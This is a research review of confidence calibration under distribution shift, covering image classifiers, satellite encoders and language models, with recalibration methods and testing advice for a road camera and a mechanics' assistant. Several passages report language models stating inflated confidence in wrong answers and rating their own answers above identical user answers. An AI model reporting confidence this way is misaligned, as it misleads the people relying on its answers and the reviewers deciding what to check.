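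These encouraging results all come from photographs like those found on the web. Hekler and colleagues adapted four of their models to breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin images and retinal scans. When they distorted the skin images, calibration error rose as accuracy fell in all four models, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They conclude that the earlier robustness came from extensive pretraining on similar images, not from the network designs. This is plausible but untested, because they did not vary the pretraining separately. Minderer and colleagues found that increasing one model family's pretraining data from 1.3 million to 300 million images barely changed its calibration on ordinary ImageNet images. The medical results also favored convolutional networks over transformers, the reverse of what Minderer and colleagues suggested.

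### Satellite images: similar models that fail differently

*Beyond Accuracy*, an August 2026 study of geospatial foundation models, directly tests whether large pretrained models stay calibrated in a specialized field. It compares 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for a later layer to classify. Eight were pretrained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, and the last was a baseline with random filters. The researchers kept each encoder fixed, trained a small final layer for each of four classification datasets, and added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities.

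On clean images, the two pretrained groups were almost equal, with an average accuracy of 84.7% for the satellite encoders and 83.9% for the others, and an ECE of 3.4% and 3.8%. Under distortion, their average ECE was as follows:

| Distortion | Pretraining images | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Satellite or aerial | 12% | 40% | 56% |
| Cloud | Ordinary | 9% | 24% | 39% |
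| Sensor noise | Satellite or aerial | 29% | 69% | 74% |
| Sensor noise | Ordinary | 14% | 43% | 55% |
| Motion blur | Satellite or aerial | 5% | 17% | 33% |
| Motion blur | Ordinary | 4% | 7% | 19% |

Almost all of this error was overconfidence. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable, since the most severe setting covers the whole image with cloud, and average accuracy there fell to 15%. A safe model would have reported very low confidence on such images. But as severity rose, refusing the least confident 10% of outputs improved accuracy less and less, and eventually not at all. In a vehicle with a similar fault, the fallback would still reject some images, but those images would be hardly more likely to be mislabeled than the ones it accepted.

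The researchers suggest that the groups differed because the satellite encoders' internal representations changed less when the images deteriorated, so the final layer had less information with which to lower its score. The evidence is correlational, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had a similarly stable representation but the fewest confident errors of the kind the researchers counted. The groups also differed in network design, size and training procedure.

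None of the remedies the researchers tried restored calibration. At cloud severity 3, temperature scaling changed the satellite group's ECE from 40.0% to 40.3%. A final layer based on a Gaussian process, which represents uncertainty about the function it has learned, roughly halved calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images. Ensembles helped a little and sometimes worsened calibration. This is weaker evidence against ensembles than it appears, because the five members shared one encoder and only the final layer was retrained, whereas Ovadia and colleagues averaged entirely separate networks.

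*Beyond Accuracy* also found almost no relation between the encoders' ECE rankings on clean images and their rankings at cloud severity 3. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. Sampling noise may explain part of this, because clean ECE ranged only from 2.0% to 6.4% and three of the four test sets had about 1,000 images, too few to separate such similar values reliably. Either way, clean ECE did not help in choosing an encoder for cloudy conditions.

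### Why synthetic distortions do not stand in for real change

Most of these experiments rely on artificial distortions because they are easy to produce and adjust, and the correct label is already known. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, tested whether such distortions reveal how a model responds to new kinds of object. They trained networks to recognise 25 broad categories, such as dogs, from 383 subtypes, and then tested them on 3,872 other subtypes of the same categories. For a ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 60.7%, but average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. ECE rose from 2.5% to 21.7%.

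They then distorted the familiar images until the network lost as much accuracy as it had on the new subtypes. Confidence fell by an average of 18.6 points across 14 types of distortion, compared with 10.8 points for the new subtypes. If accuracy fell by about 30 points in both cases, distortion would add about 12 points of overconfidence and new subtypes almost 20. Confidence fell more under distortion on all four datasets in this comparison. Networks seem to lower their confidence much more when an image looks degraded than when a clear image shows an unfamiliar version of a known category.

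The scores also became worse at ranking predictions, so no rescaling could fully fix the problem. The effect was smaller on a collection of plants and animals with 3,427 species in the training data, where the ResNet-50 lost 12.6 points of accuracy and 3.6 points of confidence. Su and colleagues trained their main networks from scratch; pretraining reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it. For the camera, an equivalent shift would be fallen scaffolding on a bright day when all the obstructions in the training data were vehicles, cones and barriers. A test with artificial fog would probably overstate how much the classifier's confidence drops when it encounters such an object.

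Natural test collections such as ImageNet-V2 are closer to operating conditions, but they are fixed sets of images. None of these experiments followed a model through months of use as its sensors aged and its surroundings changed. Studies outside the laboratory often omit calibration, as in the heart-disease validations that van Amsterdam analysed. *Beyond Accuracy* describes EarthShift, a benchmark that tests satellite models on new regions, sensors and time periods. Accuracy fell by roughly 15 to 20 percent in these tests, but the benchmark does not measure calibration.

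### A shift test for the camera

The engineer should fix the network, the temperature and the threshold before the test begins. Refitting the temperature on night images would test a different system from the one that will be running when the next unplanned condition occurs. Minderer et al. and Hekler et al. excluded their recalibration images from the distorted test sets, because a blurred copy of a calibration image is not new data. The engineer should test the original scores as well as the recalibrated ones, since the EVA results show that recalibration can make a model worse under shift.

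When choosing which shifts to test, the engineer should start from the operating domain and foreseeable departures from it. For the camera, this means real images taken in darkness, low sun, rain and snow, and through a dirty lens, in several districts and with more than one copy of the camera. Some combinations need their own images, because good results at night and in rain do not establish good results on a rainy night. Artificial distortions can help the engineer find the point at which confidence starts to fail, and therefore where to collect real images. The engineer should record the strength of these distortions in physical terms, such as blur width in pixels, because *Beyond Accuracy* warns that one severity grade can mean different physical conditions in different datasets.

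To test the response to new kinds of obstruction, the engineer can remove all roadworks from the training data, retrain the network, measure its confidence on roadworks, and then repeat this for fallen trees and other types. This evaluates the training method more than the finished network, which will have been trained on all of these types, but it indicates how the network may respond to a type that nobody collected. The engineer can test for label shift with the existing test images. If obstructions become ten times as common, the engineer can give the obstructed images more weight and recalculate the error rates.

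For each condition, the test report should give the accuracy, the average confidence, the share of outputs accepted and, as for the original test set, a count of errors by score. The share accepted shows whether the fallback works when accuracy drops. If accuracy at night falls to 60%, the design is safe but slow if the vehicle rejects nearly every image, but the fallback has failed if the vehicle still accepts most of them.

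ECE alone is particularly unsuitable for comparing conditions. Minderer and colleagues show that its sampling bias depends on accuracy and tends to be larger when accuracy is closer to 50%. A fall in accuracy from 95% to 60% can therefore raise the estimated ECE even if true calibration has not changed.

If a sample of $n$ independent accepted "clear" labels contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about $3/n$. To show that at most one accepted "clear" label in 1,000 is wrong at night, the engineer therefore needs about 3,000 such labels without an error, and another 3,000 for each additional condition. Testing more conditions also makes it more likely that at least one passes by chance. If 20 conditions all had error rates slightly above one in 1,000, about one of them would pass.

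Passing a calibration test counts only for the shifts tested. At severity 3, the encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs had an average ECE of 7% under motion blur and 43% under sensor noise, so a team that tested only blur would have seen almost no problem. Swin-Tiny, the best-calibrated encoder under cloud at that severity, was only average under blur. The safety case should name each tested condition and its range, such as rain up to a stated rate, and make no claim about confidence outside those limits.

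## Confidence from language models on unfamiliar tasks

An engineer can list most of the conditions a road camera will meet, but a language model may receive almost any request. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its "confidence" can mean several different things. Suppose the vehicle's operator gives its mechanics an assistant built on a language model. Answers with a confidence score of 0.9 or more go straight to the mechanic, and the rest go to an engineer for review. The danger is a wrong answer with a high score, for example that the camera needs no realignment after the windscreen is replaced.

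### What each kind of score refers to

| Source of the score | What the number describes |
|---|---|
| Token probability | How likely the model is to produce this token next |
| Stated percentage | Nothing fixed, since the number is itself generated text |
| Agreement among repeated answers | How likely another answer to the same question is to mean the same |
| Output trained on the model's results, before it reasons | How likely the model is to answer this question correctly |
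| Output trained on the model's results, after it answers | How likely this particular answer is to be right |

In a multiple-choice test, the answer is a single letter, and its token probability works much like a classifier's score. Free text is harder to score because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Suppose the assistant would answer the windscreen question with "Yes" 50% of the time, "It does" 30%, "Realign it" 10% and "No" 10%. The most likely wording has a probability of 0.5, but the probability of some form of yes is 0.9. Neither number is the probability that the camera needs realigning. For longer answers, engineers often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) does this for one of its baselines. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4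 then give a score of 0.6, which isn't the probability of any event.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's confidence by sampling many answers to a question, grouping them by meaning and taking the share in the largest group. Different wordings of the same answer therefore count as agreement. But a model that gives the same wrong answer in 95 of 100 samples still gets a confidence of 0.95.

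The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects to confidence stated as a percentage because a language model learns how people express certainty without learning how often those people are right. The objection is fair for a model that hasn't been trained to state its confidence. However, developers can train a model to output a number and reward it when that number matches how often the model's answers are right. An attacker who controls part of the input can also manipulate a stated percentage.

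### How post-training affects calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the pre-trained model was highly calibrated on a subset of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, reduced its calibration.

Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation. Pre-training minimises the same kind of log-likelihood penalty that engineers use for image classifiers. If a model put 70% of its probability on one meaning but was right only 60% of the time, it could lower the penalty by shifting some of that probability elsewhere. Pre-training should make this easy improvement, provided the model can predict from the question alone which answer it is likely to give. Reinforcement learning optimises a different objective, and step-by-step reasoning makes the final answer hard to predict.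 Nakkiran and colleagues prove only part of this argument, but their experiments fit it. Across models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, only pre-trained models that answered without written reasoning were reliably calibrated.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured how post-training affects calibration in six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. On MMLU, with confidence taken from token probabilities, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.2% for the pre-trained versions and 22.0% for the post-trained versions in their usual chat format. Accuracy rose by only 4.8 percentage points. Post-training also raised ECE when the models stated their confidence as a percentage or as a verbal rating from "very low" to "very high".

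When identical answers were presented as either the model's own or the user's, the model's stated confidence percentages were 18 points higher on average for the "own" answers, and its verbal ratings, converted to numbers, were 27 points higher. An engineer who changes the layout of the prompt may therefore change the confidence scores even if the answers stay the same.

### Recent commercial models

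ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models for an answer and a percentage on 200 unpublished four-choice questions. Some required spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic or recall of a particular word in a book. Others were unknowable without having been there, such as the colour of a certain Madrid kiosk on a given day. Brier scores ranged from 0.103, for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five models did worse than that.

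Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.103, compared with the 0.143 it would have received for stating 82.7% confidence in every answer, so its stated confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models as agents that answer questions from evidence, and found severe overconfidence in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when the evidence was buried. In that condition, Sol gave 118 answers a confidence of 90% or more. Their average confidence was 98.4%, but only 81.4% were right, so the error rate was almost twelve times what the scores implied. Anthropic's Fable 5 was only mildly overconfident with buried evidence and was close to calibrated with clean evidence.

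In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) used open conjectures in geometry, which were certainly unfamiliar tasks. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 that it rated as at least 50% likely to be within its reach, and gave a probability of solving each one before trying. The researchers removed unclear or already solved problems, leaving 87. The average stated probability was 61.7%, but the model solved only nine (10.3%), which gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 51.3%. Choosing only conjectures with high estimates probably increased the error, because it favours overestimates.

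The ranking was still useful. A solved problem had a higher score than an unsolved one in about 71% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The model solved four of the 17 problems rated 75% or more and five of the other 70. But the ranking figure is imprecise because there were only nine successes, and several shared a single line of argument.

### Recalibrating from agreement

Three 2026 papers fit or train a confidence score on one set of questions and test it on others. Each tests its own method, on models with at most 30 billion parameters. The papers calculate ECE with different bins, so their ECE figures can be compared only within a paper.

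Zollo and colleagues' method, BASC, does not require known correct answers. For each calibration question, it samples two answers from the language model and records whether they agree. One comparison gives little information about a single question, but across many questions with similar token probabilities, the share of agreements estimates the average self-consistency, which is the probability that a repeated answer would agree with the first. BASC uses isotonic regression to map the token-probability score to this share, and after calibration it needs only one answer per question. A second version first trains a small predictor on the model's internal values to get a more informative score.

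Let $C$ be the final score, $S$ the self-consistency and $Z$ 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

$$|E[Z \mid C]-C| \;\le\; |E[S \mid C]-C| + |E[Z-S \mid C]|.$$

BASC guarantees that the first term on the right becomes small on average as the calibration set grows, if later questions come from the same distribution. Nothing limits the second term, which is large when the model repeats the same wrong answers.

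Zollo and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on two mathematics datasets and six of them on three sets of science and general-knowledge questions. To create distribution shift, they calibrated on one dataset and tested on another of the same type, or calibrated on some languages and tested on others. The table gives average ECE.

| Score | Maths, same dataset | Maths, other dataset | Knowledge, same dataset | Knowledge, other dataset | Other languages |
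|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 10.2% | 10.1% | 29.3% | 29.0% | 13.5% |
| Stated percentage | 13.5% | 13.5% | 40.1% | 39.8% | 17.5% |
| BASC on token probability | 4.5% | 14.0% | 9.4% | 18.0% | 8.1% |
| BASC with trained predictor | 4.6% | 9.5% | 11.9% | 15.7% | 7.6% |
| Agreement among 100 answers | 3.7% | 3.5% | 14.4% | 14.1% | 4.5% |

BASC on token probabilities had the lowest ECE of any label-free method on matching data, averaging 6.9% over all tasks. When Zollo and colleagues moved it from one mathematics dataset to another, its ECE tripled and exceeded that of the raw token probabilities, so an engineer would have done better to use the raw probabilities on the new problems. The researchers suggest this happened because the relation between token probability and agreement differs between datasets.

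The raw scores hardly change between columns because they were not fitted to either dataset. Agreement among 100 answers also involves no fitting. It did best under every shift but took a hundred times as much computation per question. Its ECE on knowledge questions was 14%, which shows how far self-consistency can differ from correctness.

### Training a model to report confidence

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, train a model to give one score before it reasons and another after it answers. During training, the model attempts each problem $N$ times. The target for the early score is the share of those attempts that succeed, and the target for the later score is 1 or 0, depending on whether that attempt was right. The reward for each score $p$ with target $t$ is

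$$1-(p-t)^2,$$

which is highest on average when the score equals the expected value of its target. Further rewards for right answers and correct formatting prevent the model from earning reward by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

They trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They then tested the later score on new problems of the same kind and on three other collections: GPQA (difficult science questions), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and SimpleQA (short factual questions that both models almost always got wrong). The last two columns show results for 30-billion-parameter models trained in other ways.

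| Test questions | CALIBER, 7B | CALIBER, 30B | Early score only, 30B | Rewarded only for right answers, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 2.8% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 16.2% |
| GPQA | 9.3% | 2.5% | 19.0% | 40.0% |
| TriviaQA | 8.2% | 11.1% | 18.3% | 41.8% |
| SimpleQA | 29.6% | 39.9% | 75.6% | 94.2% |

The model with only an early score seems to have given nearly every question a score of about 0.80. Its ranking was no better than chance, and its ECE and accuracy add up to about 0.80 on all three unfamiliar collections. A score of 0.80 happened to be close to its accuracy on the training task, so the model looks as good as CALIBER on familiar mathematics, but on SimpleQA it was right 5% of the time.

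CALIBER did much better, and on GPQA the larger model's calibration carried over almost completely. On SimpleQA, its accuracy was also 5%, so an ECE of 39.9% means its average confidence was probably about 45%. Another method Finlay and colleagues tested had a slightly lower ECE on that benchmark. Reasoning also changed the score only slightly. On the unfamiliar questions, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5 points for right answers and fell by 4 for wrong ones.

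Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two training targets. For the smaller model, the swapped version had a slightly lower ECE than the original on mathematics (2.4%) but a far higher one on SimpleQA (52.9%), so the wrong design looked better on mathematics. The mathematics figures may be a little optimistic, because the team chose which saved copy of each model to evaluate using the same test problems. They also simplified most of the rival methods, which made the comparison more controlled but may have weakened those methods.

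### Fine-tuning on a narrow task

A developer who adapts a general model to workshop questions would probably fine-tune it, or train it further on a small specialised dataset. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* that this soon damages calibration. As they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, accuracy rose from 93.0% to 93.4% while ECE rose from 2.8% to 6.3%. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to the letter of its answer.

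Their method, EUA-Cal, saves a copy of the model from before or soon after the start of fine-tuning. It then penalises the final model for moving too far from the copy's predictions, and from probabilities based on how closely each question resembles the typical question for each answer in the copy's internal representation. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and tested it on three other sets as well:

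| Test questions | Ordinary fine-tuning, ECE | EUA-Cal, ECE | EUA-Cal, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, as in training | 6.5% | 1.7% | 92.7% |
| SciQ | 6.7% | 2.5% | 92.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 18.3% | 9.3% | 77.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.4% | 12.5% | 73.1% |

EUA-Cal roughly halved ECE on the harder sets, but it was still five to seven times as high as on ARC-Easy. The drop in accuracy seems to matter more than the change of subject, since calibration barely suffered on SciQ, which is a different collection. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on ARC-Challenge itself, EUA-Cal's ECE on that set was 3.6%, so including some of the harder questions in training would have helped considerably.

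In all three papers, "unfamiliar" means only that the test questions were absent from the data used to fit the score. The language models may have seen similar material in pre-training. The conjectures that Khaitan and colleagues used are closer to a task that is new to the model itself, and overconfidence was far greater on them than in most of these tests.

### Referring uncertain answers to a person

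Nakkiran and colleagues define calibration relative to an evaluation dataset, such as one collection of trivia questions. No dataset represents everything a user might ask, so nobody can test the claim that an assistant is calibrated for open-ended use. For the workshop assistant, the distribution consists of the questions that mechanics send and how often they send each kind. It also includes whatever else affects the answer or the score, including the standing instructions, the manuals the assistant can search, the model version and the time allowed for reasoning. A software update can therefore cause a distribution shift even if the mechanics keep asking the same questions.

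The operator can test a narrower claim, such as "of the answers that reach mechanics without review, at most 1% are wrong, for brake and camera questions like those sent in March". The operator needs a random sample of real requests and engineers who grade the answers without seeing the scores. The engineers need a rule for partly right answers, because a correct procedure with the wrong torque may be as dangerous as an entirely wrong answer. The rule of three sets the upper limit on the error rate at three divided by the sample size, so about 300 independent accepted answers without an error would support the 1% limit.

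The engineers can imitate unfamiliar questions by leaving a whole topic, such as high-voltage batteries, out of the data they use to fit the score and then testing on that topic. They should also test on questions that the manuals don't answer. For each group, they should count the wrong answers that pass and measure the share of answers that go to review.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results show how a confidence threshold can fail. When the evidence was buried, a threshold of 90 would have passed 118 answers, 22 of them wrong. It would have stopped five answers with scores from 60 to 89, four of them wrong. The few low scores were informative, but most of the wrong answers had high scores.

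If the scores rank answers well but are numerically wrong, the operator can instead send a fixed share to review, such as the lowest-scored 20%. This makes the engineers' workload predictable but doesn't limit how many wrong answers pass. If a new vehicle model arrives and most questions about it get wrong answers, 80% of the answers still pass. A threshold would send more answers to review in that case only if scores fell along with accuracy. On SimpleQA, the model that Finlay and colleagues rewarded only for right answers had an average confidence of about 99%, but about 95% of its answers were wrong. A threshold of 0.9 would have passed more than nine in ten of its answers.

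The operator can reduce this risk by sending every question outside a list of tested topics to a person, whatever the model's confidence score. The filter that identifies those topics is also a classifier, so the engineers need to test it on questions from outside the list as well as inside.

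## Recalibrating a model so that its confidence survives shift

Developers can respond to unreliable confidence scores by sending unfamiliar inputs to a person, or by adjusting the scores so that they fall when accuracy does. Temperature scaling on data like the training data doesn't achieve this adjustment, so researchers have proposed several other methods. Each requires different data and makes different assumptions about how the inputs will shift.

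An ensemble needs no data from the new conditions, but it helps only if its separately trained members disagree about strange images. If three networks give "clear" shares of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.30, the average is 0.68 and the vehicle slows. But if the training data contained no fallen scaffolding and all three networks give an image of it a high "clear" share, averaging doesn't help.

### Fitting the calibrator on corrupted images

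A calibrator fitted only on clean images has no data on how the model behaves when its accuracy collapses. In *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020) therefore added random noise to the calibration images at ten strengths, chosen so that accuracy fell in even steps to the level of guessing. They fitted ordinary calibrators to these noisy images and tested them on other distortions, such as rotation for CIFAR-10 and blur for ImageNet. The table gives the average ECE over all test distortions.

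| Network | Temperature scaling, clean set | Temperature scaling, noisy set | Isotonic regression, clean set | Isotonic regression, noisy set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG19 | 15.8% | 5.3% | 17.6% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 15.0% | 10.7% | 16.5% | 7.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4.9% | 5.0% | 14.2% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 4.5% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| ImageNet, Xception | 6.8% | 6.0% | 13.0% | 10.1% |

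Adding noisy images to the fitting data improved isotonic regression in every row, but it doubled the calibration error of temperature scaling for VGG19 on ImageNet. Temperature scaling has to use the same temperature for clean and badly degraded images. If the noisy images raise $T$ from 1 to 2.5, a justified confidence of 0.99 on a clean image drops to 0.86, and the vehicle slows unnecessarily. On clean ImageNet images, temperature scaling fitted with noise was about as badly calibrated as no scaling. Isotonic regression didn't have this problem, although it can change some predicted labels when there are more than two classes.

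Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, avoid the compromise by fitting separate temperatures to the original calibration set and to each of five increasingly pixelated copies of it. They then calculate the model's average confidence on new images and use the temperature from the set with the closest average. This takes about 100 new images, without labels. On ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of black-and-white drawings, the method's ECE was 10.7%, compared with 16.1% for ordinary temperature scaling. On Office-Home, where models trained on one kind of picture (such as clip art) classify another (such as product photographs), its average ECE was 14.3%, slightly worse than the 13.9% for ordinary temperature scaling.

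The method assumes that a given drop in confidence corresponds to the same drop in accuracy for pixelated images as for the new ones. Su and colleagues' results are evidence against this, since confidence fell much less on unfamiliar subtypes than on distorted images with the same loss of accuracy. Matching by average confidence would therefore select a set that is too mildly pixelated, and the scores would stay too high.

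### Fitting on several known conditions

An engineer with labelled images from several conditions can fit a separate temperature for each condition, but a new image doesn't come labelled with its condition. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) therefore predicts the temperature from the image itself. The method labels every calibration image with the temperature of its condition, then fits a linear regression that predicts those temperatures from the network's internal features.

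The day and night classifier needed a temperature of 0.64 by day and 8.1 at night. If the lighting can be inferred from its features, the regression could predict both temperatures, and the scores would become 0.99 by day and 0.59 at night. An image taken at dusk might get the midpoint temperature, about 4.4, and a score of 0.66, but that score would need to be checked against the classifier's accuracy at dusk.

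Yu and colleagues fitted their method to microscope images of cells from four laboratory experiments and tested it on images from 14 others. For a ResNet-50, average ECE on the new experiments was 5.3%, compared with 13.8% for a single temperature. The improvement over a single temperature was smaller on distorted ImageNet images (from 5.7% to 4.6%) and on photographs of landmarks (from 10.8% to 9.8%). They calculated ECE separately for each condition and then averaged the results, because a single temperature that looked well calibrated on the pooled ImageNet data was much worse on individual distortions.

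The method should work when the new condition resembles one or more of the old ones, or is a mixture of them. For an input unlike any of them, the regression extrapolates, and the resulting temperature may be unsuitable.

### Scaling by distance from the training data

Density-aware calibration needs no shifted data. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, give each image $x$ its own temperature,

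$$T(x) = w_0 + \sum_l w_l\, d_l(x),$$

where $d_l(x)$ is the distance from the image to its $k$-th nearest training image, measured in the features of layer $l$. For ImageNet they compare each image with 1% of the training set and use $k = 10$. They fit the weights $w_l$ on an ordinary calibration set and don't allow negative values, so a greater distance can never raise confidence. The labels stay the same, but the ranking of images by confidence can change, which a single temperature can't achieve in a two-class problem.

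Adding the distance term to temperature scaling lowered ECE, averaged over clean and distorted images, from 6.6% to 4.8% for DenseNet-169 on ImageNet and from 11.5% to 6.5% for VGG16 on CIFAR-100. A vision transformer benefited little, with an ECE of 3.8% without calibration, 4.2% after temperature scaling and 3.8% once the distance term was added. Adding the term to one other calibrator on CIFAR-100 raised ECE from 11.0% to 15.0%.

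The method assumes that the network represents unfamiliar inputs differently from familiar ones. *Beyond Accuracy* suggests that this assumption can fail, because the satellite encoders that were most overconfident under cloud tended to have internal representations that changed less. Such an encoder would place a cloudy image close to clear ones, and the distance term would barely lower its score. The weights also come from ordinary images, so the method has to extrapolate from slightly unusual inputs to very unusual ones.

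### Reweighting with unlabelled images

Sometimes the engineer has plenty of images from the new condition but no labels for them. Importance weighting reuses the old labelled images and gives more weight to the kinds that have become common. The weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $p$ is the old distribution of inputs and $q$ the new one. If night images rise from 10% to 50% of the total, each night image gets a weight of 5 and each day image a weight of 0.56. The weighted accuracy of the day and night classifier is then 0.79, which matches its accuracy on the new mix, though a score of 0.79 is still wrong for both day and night.

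Because $p$ and $q$ are unknown for real images, *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Park, Bastani and colleagues, 2020) estimates the weight by training a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. If this classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives an image a probability $g$ of being old, the weight is $(1-g)/g$. The paper proves an upper bound on the calibration error under shift, which grows with the second classifier's error. If no weight exceeds $U$, the bound multiplies that error by $(1+U)^4$, or 1,296 when $U = 5$. The bound may be loose, but it explains why large weights are a problem.

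The proof assumes that the correct label for a given input stays the same and that every kind of new input also occurs in the old data. Snow scenes violate the second assumption if the calibration set contains no snow, because there are no snow images to reweight. Park and colleagues try to reduce this problem by learning features that are similar for old and new images.

Salvador and colleagues tested this method on ImageNet-Sketch and found an ECE of 38.8%. A second reweighting method had an ECE of 52.2%, compared with 22.3% for the unadjusted scores. On Office-Home, however, the second method had the lowest average ECE of any method tested, at 11.3%. The Office-Home models had trained on unlabelled images of the new kind, which probably brought the features of the old and new images closer together and made the weights easier to estimate.

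*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) applies importance weights to temperature scaling. Its gold standard is a calibrator fitted on labelled images from the new condition, so an engineer who can label a few thousand night images should fit a calibrator on them instead of estimating weights.

### Adding unrelated images, and a test on real shifts

Most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who tested their own methods, often on artificial distortions. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, had no method of their own to promote and used eight tasks with real shifts:

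| Images | Classes | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Objects (Living17) | 17 | Subtypes within each category |
| Objects (Entity30) | 30 | Subtypes within each category |
| Tissue slides | 2 | Hospital and staining |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | Scanner, patients, frequency of disease |
| Retinal photographs | 5 | Equipment, country, frequency of disease |
| Mammograms | 4 | Scanner |
| Wildlife cameras | 182 | Location, frequency of species |
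| Photographs of objects (DomainNet) | 345 | Photographs replaced by clip art, paintings, sketches and other drawings |

They trained 420 models. For each task they used six network designs with random starting weights and four or five large pretrained models, and trained each with five different penalties. They then compared ten versions of recalibration and tested adding density-aware calibration to several of them. They did not test importance weighting, corrupted calibration sets or fitting on several conditions.

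For single models, the most effective repair was to add photographs of textures, such as fabric or bark, to the calibration set, with labels that make every class equally likely. The model is usually too confident about textures, so adding them raises the fitted temperature. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, including the medical ones, whose images look nothing like textures.

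The textures mattered more than the choice of calibrator. Energy-based scaling, which Kim and Kwon published in 2024, sets a temperature for each image from the overall size of its logits and is designed to use texture images. It had earlier produced the best results on artificial distortions. But when Roschewitz and colleagues gave the other calibrators the same textures, they found no significant difference among the calibrators, and plain temperature scaling did at least as well. Density-aware calibration helped substantially on mammograms, made little difference on chest X-rays and both sets of objects, and worsened some calibrators on tissue slides.

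Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on familiar data. Roschewitz and colleagues saw this trade-off on five of the eight tasks: both sets of objects, retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. A higher temperature lowers confidence everywhere, so the model is probably underconfident on familiar data, which reduces the camera vehicle's speed more than its safety. In a two-class problem, though, a stricter threshold can achieve the same result as temperature scaling with textures.

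The amount of texture data matters too. Roschewitz and colleagues chose about one texture for every ten ordinary calibration images after comparing results on familiar and shifted data. An engineer facing an unknown shift can't make that comparison, so the reported gains may be slightly optimistic. The main comparisons also average over several network designs, so a particular network may not improve.

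Two changes to training made the raw scores better calibrated. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower number, and entropy regularisation penalises outputs that concentrate on one class. For models trained from scratch and not recalibrated, combining the two gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and halved it on both sets of objects. Neither change alone was as consistent. After recalibration, no training penalty had a consistent advantage, so an engineer who recalibrates doesn't need them.

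Starting from a large pretrained model helped with every calibrator they used. They attribute this to pretraining rather than size, because larger models trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated.

Ensembles of three models also improved calibration under shift. On shifted data, scaling each member before averaging worked better than scaling the average, but on familiar data it worked worse. A likely reason is that averaging calibrated members makes the scores slightly underconfident, and a temperature fitted afterwards on familiar images corrects this. Textures, which helped single models, often made ensembles worse, perhaps because they lowered confidence that averaging had already reduced. Ensembles of pretrained models, each with ordinary temperature scaling before averaging, gave the best results overall.

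### Models adapted by prompt tuning

Prompt tuning adapts an image-and-text model such as CLIP by learning a few input vectors that accompany the class names, without changing the model's weights. The tuned model can still classify images into classes that were absent from tuning, but it tends to be overconfident in those predictions.

Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, add two penalties during tuning. The first favours a large and consistent gap between the correct class's logit and its nearest rival. The second keeps the average and spread of the class representations close to those of the original CLIP. They tested seven tuning methods, both on the classes used for tuning and on new ones. The table gives ECE on the new classes for three of the methods, averaged over 11 datasets:

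| Tuning method | Tuned only | With temperature scaling | With the two penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 12.5% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| MaPLe | 5.8% | 7.3% | 4.2% |
| KgCoOp | 3.7% | 5.2% | 3.3% |

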